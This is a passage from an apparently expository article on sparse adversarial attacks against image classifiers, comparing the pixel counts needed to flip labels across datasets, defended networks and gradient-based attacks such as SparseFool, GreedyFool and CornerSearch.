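The square-root rule predicts 14 pixels. Real networks also shrink the image as they process it. Some layers do this by striding, which means computing outputs only at regular intervals, and others do it by averaging. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that replacing strided layers with average pooling makes the gradients smaller.

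Shafahi and colleagues studied enlarged MNIST digits and proved for the L2 norm that the best achievable robustness, relative to image size, is the same at every enlargement. They note that similar results hold for other measures, including the number of changed pixels. Doubling an image's width and height doubles the L2 change needed to fool every possible classifier. The equivalent for pixel counts is changing four times as many pixels, which is the same share of the image.

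Networks with ordinary training fell well short of this doubling, and the ones for enlarged digits were much easier to fool. After adversarial training, the needed L2 change doubled from 28 by 28 pixels to 56 by 56, and again to 112 by 112. At least for enlarged digits, then, the extra fragility comes from the training, not the number of pixels.

### What else differs between the datasets

Comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10 gives the clearest evidence that image size isn't the only cause. CornerSearch changed a median of 7 pixels on MNIST. CIFAR-10 images have 31% more pixels, so the square-root rule predicts a median of 8, but CornerSearch's median there was 2.

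A weak attack on MNIST can't explain the whole gap, because the proofs in the previous section show that the true median is at least 7 pixels on one small MNIST network, while the CIFAR-10 median is at most 2. Colour may explain part of the gap, since changing a colour pixel alters three input values. In the linear argument, this makes a CIFAR-10 pixel about 1.5 times as powerful as an MNIST pixel and lowers the prediction from 8 pixels to between 4 and 5. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the images or the networks.

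Shafahi and colleagues found a similar gap for dense changes. They compared CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 input values, with digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136. Both tasks have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attributed this to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 images.

Differences like these could distort the exponents above. If something other than size multiplies the ImageNet count by a factor $f$, the exponent shifts by $\ln f/\ln 49$. Several earlier results show how large $f$ can be.

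| What differs | Pixel counts | Factor | Shift in the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset: CIFAR-10 or MNIST, under CornerSearch | 2 or 7 | 3.5 | 0.32 |
| Training: standard or adversarial ResNet-18, under SparseFool | 13 or 25 | 1.9 | 0.17 |
| Architecture: VGG-16 or DenseNet-161 on ImageNet, under SparseFool | 90 or 146 | 1.6 | 0.12 |

A dataset effect as large as the one between MNIST and CIFAR-10 could turn a true exponent of 0.2 or 0.8 into a measured 0.5. The agreement among the exponents in the first table doesn't rule this out, because every pair compares the same two datasets.

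Datasets also differ in their number of classes, and having more wrong labels should make a flip easier. Merging ImageNet's classes into nine should therefore make a flip harder, but SparseFool's median on the merged version was no higher than some of the medians Modas and colleagues found on networks with all the classes. Either the number of classes matters little, or something else about the merged test offsets its effect.

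The networks also differ in clean accuracy. Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 network and nine-class ResNet-50 both label over 90% of images correctly, while a standard ResNet-50 labels only about 76% correctly on the full set of classes. Leaving out misclassified images doesn't fully correct for this, because a less accurate network is likely to have lower confidence in its correct answers too. Croce and Hein's ResNet-50 may also have been adversarially trained, which would have raised both of its counts.

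### Defended networks

For most defended networks, the number of pixels needed rises much less from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. The table applies the matching-budget method to Yan and Lau's results for networks trained against small L∞ changes. Each comparison starts from the share of images that survive sparse-AutoAttack at 20 pixels on CIFAR-10.

| CIFAR-10 network | Surviving at 20 pixels | ImageNet network | Matching budget | Exponent |
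|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 7.6% | ResNet-18 | 32 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.6% | Two ResNet-50s | 50 | 0.24 |
| XCiT-S12, a small transformer | 8.9% | XCiT-S12 | about 140 | 0.50 |

No interpolation was needed for the two ResNet-50s, because the attack failed on exactly 7.6% of images for each model at 50 pixels. The transformer's pixel count is extrapolated, because the attack still failed on 14.7% of its images at 100 pixels, the largest number tested.

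The rise is small partly because clean accuracy is lower on ImageNet, and images that were already misclassified count as flipped. If the CIFAR-10 network labelled 85% of images correctly and the ImageNet networks 60%, comparing equal shares of the correctly labelled images would raise the ResNet-18's exponent from 0.12 to about 0.20 and the ResNet-50s' exponents from 0.24 to between 0.34 and 0.37. These would still be below the value for standard networks.

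The linear argument instead predicts that defended networks have exponents closer to 1 than standard ones do. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues strengthened adversarial training, the sum of the gradient entries grew more slowly with image size and eventually stopped growing. If the sum stays constant, a typical entry shrinks as $1/d$, and the number of full-range changes should grow in proportion to $d$, which is an exponent of 1.

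The mismatch may arise partly because the gradients of defended ImageNet networks are very uneven. Yan and Lau measured this with the kurtosis of the predicted pixel effects, which equals 3 for a bell curve and rises when a few values are extreme. It was 11 to 31 on their CIFAR-10 networks, 55 on the standard ImageNet network and 250 to 410 on the defended convolutional ImageNet networks. If a few pixels matter far more than the rest, an attacker can flip the label by changing far fewer pixels than an estimate from the average gradient would give.

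But the pixels with the most extreme gradients weren't the useful ones. On two of the defended ImageNet networks, adding one of the top 0.1% of pixels should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, going by the gradient, but the margin rose by 0.02 to 0.05. The uneven gradients may still reflect real differences among the pixels, but nobody has shown that this is why the number of pixels needed rises so little with input size.

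## What the counts say about sensitivity to single pixels

A low pixel count guarantees that at least one of the changes has a large effect. Suppose an image has a margin of $m$, and changing $k$ pixels pushes the margin below zero. If an attacker makes the changes one at a time, the $k$ steps lower the margin by more than $m$ in total, so the average step is larger than $m/k$, and so is the largest one. If three pixels flip the frog picture, whose margin is 2.1, at least one step lowers the margin by more than 0.7.

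When changing $k$ pixels one at a time flips the label, at least one step removes more than $1/k$ of the original margin. This holds even if a smaller set of pixels would also flip the label, and it doesn't depend on the scale of the network's scores. CornerSearch's median on CIFAR-10 was 2 pixels, so on at least half of the images it attacked, a single step removed more than half of the margin. On MNIST, the median was 7, so the guaranteed share is a seventh.

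A pixel can cause the large step without having a large effect on its own. The next table gives invented margins for changing the same three pixels of the frog picture in two orders.

| Order | Start | After one pixel | After two | After three | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 2.0 |
| C, B, A | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.4 | −0.3 | 1.7 |

Both orders contain a step larger than 0.7, but it comes last, after the other two pixels have changed. In the original image, changing A alone lowers the margin by only 0.1, and changing C alone lowers it by 0.2. The bound therefore applies to the largest effect along the attack's path, not to the typical effect of a pixel in the original image. If the three pixels' effects added up, the order wouldn't matter, and one of the pixels would lower the original margin by more than 0.7 on its own.

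A classifier can be very sensitive to a single pixel even when the count is high. If at least seven pixels must change to flip an image's classification, no single change can remove the whole margin, but one might still remove 90% of it.

### Chosen pixels and random pixels

Most pixels matter far less than the ones an attack selects. Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool with random changes on four ImageNet networks. In each colour channel, they set randomly chosen values to 0 or 255, changing as many as SparseFool typically did. These random changes fooled VGG-16 on 18.2% of images, ResNet-101 on 13.2%, DenseNet-161 on 14.5% and Inception-v3 on 9.6%. SparseFool fooled all four networks on 100% of images.

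That comparison slightly favors SparseFool, which could change as many values as each image required. The random method always changed SparseFool's median number, which would have been enough for SparseFool itself on only about half the images. But Sparse-RS, an attack with a fixed pixel limit, shows a similar gap. It flipped nearly all its VGG-16 images with 50 pixels, little more than half of SparseFool's median.

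Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, added random black and white noise to digits until the label changed. They then compared the number of changed pixels with the number their Pointwise attack needed.

| MNIST classifier | Random noise, median pixels | Pointwise, median pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 44 | 9 |
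| Same kind of network, each pixel first rounded to black or white | 44 | 11 |
| L∞-trained network | 13.5 | 4 |
| Nearest neighbour (copies the label of the most similar training image) | 161 | 10 |

With at most 12 changed pixels, the standard network still classified 91% of digits correctly under random noise, but only 19% under Pointwise. Since Pointwise starts from the same kind of noise and restores pixels, most of the random changes must have been unnecessary.

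The weakness therefore lies in particular combinations of pixels, though these combinations aren't always rare. When allowed to change 150 pixels, Sparse-RS typically needed no more than 25 queries to find a combination that flipped VGG-16's prediction.

In *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su tested how much the pixel's exact position matters. They ran the attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, which gave 1,638 flips on a ResNet and 2,934 on LeNet. They then applied each successful colour change to a different pixel in the same image. The change still flipped the label in 3.1% of cases on the ResNet and 4.9% on LeNet when that pixel was chosen at random, and in 31.3% and 33.1% when it was one of the original pixel's eight neighbours.

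On the images that one pixel could flip, the same colour would have worked at about 32 of the 1,024 positions on average (3.1%), though Vargas and Su describe success at a random position as almost impossible. Only two or three of these positions would be direct neighbours of the original pixel. The researchers conclude that the vulnerability belongs to receptive fields, the patches of the image that each feed into a single unit of the network, rather than to individual pixels. The neighbour test supports this, because a convolutional network combines nearby pixels in its first layer.

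### What one pixel does during a search

Yan and Lau measured the effects of single pixels directly in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. They ran a search similar to GRS on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks and paused it just before step 1,000. For images that hadn't flipped, they ran the network on every possible one-pixel addition, using the colour the gradient favoured. They also restored each changed pixel in turn.

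The next table gives the average change in the margin for four defended networks. A negative number means the change helped the attack. The top pixels are the 0.1% ranked highest by gradient, and the last column covers most of the remaining pixels.

| Network | Restoring a changed pixel | Adding a top pixel: predicted | Adding a top pixel: actual | Adding another pixel: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
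| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, L2-trained | +0.362 | −0.564 | −0.110 | −0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, L∞-trained | +0.267 | −0.461 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| ImageNet ResNet-18, L∞-trained | +0.051 | −0.074 | +0.020 | +0.003 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, L∞-trained | +0.061 | −0.079 | +0.053 | +0.006 |

The effects can't be compared across rows, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten would multiply its effects by ten without changing any label. Within a row, the selected pixels matter far more than most others. On the L2-trained network, restoring a selected pixel raised the margin by 0.362 on average, while adding an ordinary one lowered it by 0.013, a change about 28 times smaller. On the other three networks, adding an ordinary pixel slightly raised the margin.

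The difference in these figures would probably be smaller for unaltered images. After nearly 1,000 steps, the search had found many of the useful pixels, so most of those still outside the set were less useful. The remaining images were also unusually robust, since the others had already flipped.

These single-pixel effects are also nearly additive, as the correlations of 0.95 to 1.00 for swaps showed, so a combination can flip the label without complicated interactions between its pixels. Two pixels that each remove 60% of the margin flip the label together, although neither does so alone.

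Those correlations cover two moves at a time, late in a search, so they don't prove that the effects of all $k$ pixels in the original image add up. CornerSearch reaches its low medians by combining the changes that work best individually, which is some evidence that the effects roughly add up on small images.

Ranking pixels by the gradient of the original image seems to work much worse than ranking them by their measured effects. The GreedyPixel attack ranks them by gradient and never revises the order. In Yan and Lau's tests, it failed to flip 61.1% of images on the standard CIFAR-10 network with 5 pixels, compared with 6.0% for GRS. On the standard ImageNet network with 50 pixels, it failed on 42.2%, compared with 3.3% for GRS.

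### Why the gradient mispredicts single pixels

On nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against dense changes, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel ranged from only 0.10 to 0.28. It was −0.09 on the standard network and even lower on the two networks trained against Sparse-PGD.

In the table above, changing the top-ranked pixels lowered the margin on the CIFAR-10 networks, but on average by only a fifth to a sixth of the predicted amount. On the ImageNet networks, changing them raised the margin, which was predicted to fall.

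A gradient is the slope at the pixel's current colour, and the slope can change as the colour changes. After a fraction $t$ of a colour change $v$, the gradient has shifted by at most $\lambda t\|v\|_2$, where $\lambda$ is the fastest rate at which it can change. Adding up this shift over the whole colour change gives the curvature bound behind GRS, which says that a prediction made from the initial gradient is off by at most $\lambda\|v\|_2^2/2$.

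Each of a colour pixel's three channels can move by at most 1, so $\|v\|_2^2$ is at most 3 and the error is at most $1.5\lambda$. The gradient guarantees a smaller margin after a full-range change only if the predicted fall is more than $1.5\lambda$.

For example, suppose that brightening a grey pixel by $v$ changes the margin by $-0.8v+v^2$. The slope at $v=0$ is −0.8, and $\lambda$ is 2.

| Change in brightness | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
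|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| 0.4 | −0.32 | −0.16 |
| 0.8 | −0.64 | 0 |
| 1.0 | −0.80 | +0.20 |

The gradient predicts the effect of a small change to the pixel nearly correctly, but it gives the wrong sign for a full-range change. A pixel with a smaller gradient and less curvature would have been a better choice. Yan and Lau conclude that on the defended ImageNet networks, the pixels with the largest gradients are also the most non-linear.

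They didn't measure $\lambda$, however, so the bound shows only that errors of this kind are possible. It also applies only loosely to networks with ReLU units, whose gradient can jump when a unit switches on or off. It doesn't explain why the gradient predicts removals better than additions. On the four defended ImageNet networks, the gradient's rank correlation with the true effect was 0.63 to 0.65 for restoring a changed pixel and 0.06 to 0.12 for changing a new one, although both changes can be equally large.

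The gradient is more useful for choosing a colour than its overall results suggest. On the nine defended CIFAR-10 networks, the colour chosen using the gradient was the best of the eight corner colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a random guess. On ImageNet, it was the best in 15% to 23% of cases.

In an extreme case, the gradient can point to the wrong pixels almost every time. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against 20-pixel changes from a single gradient step. The network then correctly classified 90.4% of images under that one-step attack and 77.5% of unaltered images, but none under sparse-AutoAttack with the same number of pixels.

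Zhong and colleagues scaled down the one-step attack's changes to test whether it had chosen bad positions or only changed the pixels too much. Accuracy never fell below 69.1%, so the positions were probably the main problem. However, the network had learned to resist this particular attack, so gradients should be less misleading on an ordinary network.

### How one pixel reaches the last layer

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of the previous layer. With 3 by 3 patches, one changed pixel can affect 9 positions in the first layer, 25 in the second and 49 in the third. After 16 such layers, a pixel at the centre of a 32 by 32 image can affect every position.

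Vargas and Su showed this spread with what they call propagation maps. They ran an original image and its altered copy through a ResNet and subtracted the two sets of outputs at every layer. Each layer has many filters, so at each position they took either the largest difference across the filters or the average.

In one successful attack, the change grew from a small spot until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's positions. In places, the difference was close to the largest value the original image produced in that layer. The average difference stayed about the same from layer to layer, and the differences were concentrated in a few filters.

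Changes that failed to flip the label often spread as far as those that succeeded. One failed change spread at least as strongly as a successful one and cut the network's confidence from 99% to 52%. Another also spread widely but cut confidence only from 100% to 99%. Across 318 successful and 682 failed attacks, the average difference at each layer was nearly the same for both groups. The groups differed mainly in position, with successful changes tending to lie closer to the centre of the image.

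The spread shows how a single pixel can affect the final scores, but not why only some pixels flip the label. A network usually computes its scores as weighted sums of the last hidden layer's outputs. A large disturbance to those outputs can leave the margin almost unchanged if it raises the "frog" and "cat" scores about equally, while a smaller one can flip the label from "frog" to "cat" if it lowers the "frog" score and raises the "cat" score.

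### When each pixel may change only a little

Turning a dark green pixel bright red is a large change, so a classifier that reacts to it isn't necessarily oversensitive. Modas and colleagues tested how much SparseFool depends on such changes by limiting how far each value could move from its original level, using 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-101. Raising the limit beyond about 25 of the 255 levels hardly changed the share of pixels that SparseFool needed.

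That result may partly reflect how SparseFool works, since it minimises the total amount of change and doesn't try to make each pixel's change as effective as possible. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, tested a sparser attack. GreedyFool adds the pixels with the largest gradients, recomputes the gradient after each round, and restores any pixels that didn't need to change. They ran both attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images, using an Inception-v3 with an input of 89,401 pixels. The last column multiplies GreedyFool's median by the limit.

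| Largest change allowed, in levels | SparseFool, median pixels | GreedyFool, median pixels | Pixels × levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 80.5 | 27 | 6,885 |
| 100 | 94 | 41 | 4,100 |
| 10 | 615 | 222.5 | 2,225 |
| 5 | – | 472 | 2,360 |
| 2.5 | – | 1,121 | 2,803 |

Lowering the limit on each pixel's change from 255 levels to 100 raised SparseFool's median pixel count by 17% and GreedyFool's by 52%. The count therefore varies more with the limit for an attack that makes better use of each pixel. These tests included no limit near 25 for either attack, but both needed many more pixels at a limit of 10.

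If a pixel's effect were proportional to its change, halving the limit on that change would double the number of pixels needed. The count rose roughly in this proportion when the limit fell from 10 levels to 2.5. But cutting the limit from 255 levels to 10, a factor of 25.5, raised the count only 8.2-fold. A full-range change therefore has much less than 25 times the effect of a 10-level change, which fits the curvature argument.

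The objection is partly right, because flipping this network with a few dozen pixels requires large changes, but the network is also sensitive to small ones. When each value could change by at most 10 levels, changing about 0.25% of the pixels was enough to flip half the images. At a limit of 2.5 levels, it took about 1.25%. The counts at the stricter limits are probably too high, because GreedyFool also avoided pixels where a change would be easy to see. Without that restriction, its median at 10 levels fell from 222.5 pixels to 161.

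Croce and Hein let each pixel become somewhat lighter or darker where the colours around it already varied, but allowed no change if it matched its neighbours along a row or column. Changing up to 100 pixels this way cut a standard network's accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images from about 88% to 27.6%. A hundred pixels is about a tenth of the image, far more than an unrestricted attack needs, but the changes were hard to see.

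### Sparse and dense sensitivity

A classifier can be robust to small changes in every pixel but not to large changes in a few pixels, or the reverse. For a linear classifier, the two kinds of robustness depend on different properties of the same gradient $g$.

If an attacker may change every input by at most $\varepsilon$, the margin can fall by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The smallest $\varepsilon$ that reaches the boundary is therefore the margin divided by that sum. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses a rule of this kind to certify linear classifiers. If an attacker may change only $k$ inputs, but by the full range, the margin can fall by the sum of the $k$ largest absolute values, and the smaller entries have no effect.

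Suppose two linear classifiers each have 100 inputs and a margin of 0.95, and each input can move by one unit in the harmful direction.

| Gradient | Sum of entries | Full-range changes needed | Change needed if all inputs move equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 entries of 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.095 |
| One entry of 1 and 99 of 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

The first classifier is ten times as easy to fool as the second with a dense change, but a sparse change must alter ten times as many pixels to fool it.

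Schott and colleagues found a similar pattern in real MNIST classifiers. A dense attack had to change each pixel of a digit by a median of 0.08 to fool their standard network and 0.34 to fool the L∞-trained one. By this measure, L∞ training made the network about four times as robust, but the median number of pixels an attack had to change fell from 9 to 4.

Rounding every pixel to black or white before classifying also raised the dense figure from 0.08 to 0.34, but it raised the pixel count only from 9 to 11. Most pixels in a digit are already close to black or white, so rounding erases small changes to them but does not affect a change from black to white.

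Photographs can be vulnerable both to changes in a few pixels and to tiny changes in most of them. GreedyFool fooled an Inception-v3 by changing a median of 27 pixels. Dong and colleagues also ran a standard dense attack on the same model. It altered about 80,000 of the 89,401 pixels, changing values by at most one level out of 255, and flipped the classification of 94.6% of the images.

Training a network to resist L∞ or L2 perturbations can also make it harder to flip by changing a few pixels. In Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 tests with 10 pixels, CornerSearch left 2.2% of images unflipped on a standard network, 10.8% on an L∞-trained one, 13.8% on an L2-trained one and 46.0% on an L0-trained one.
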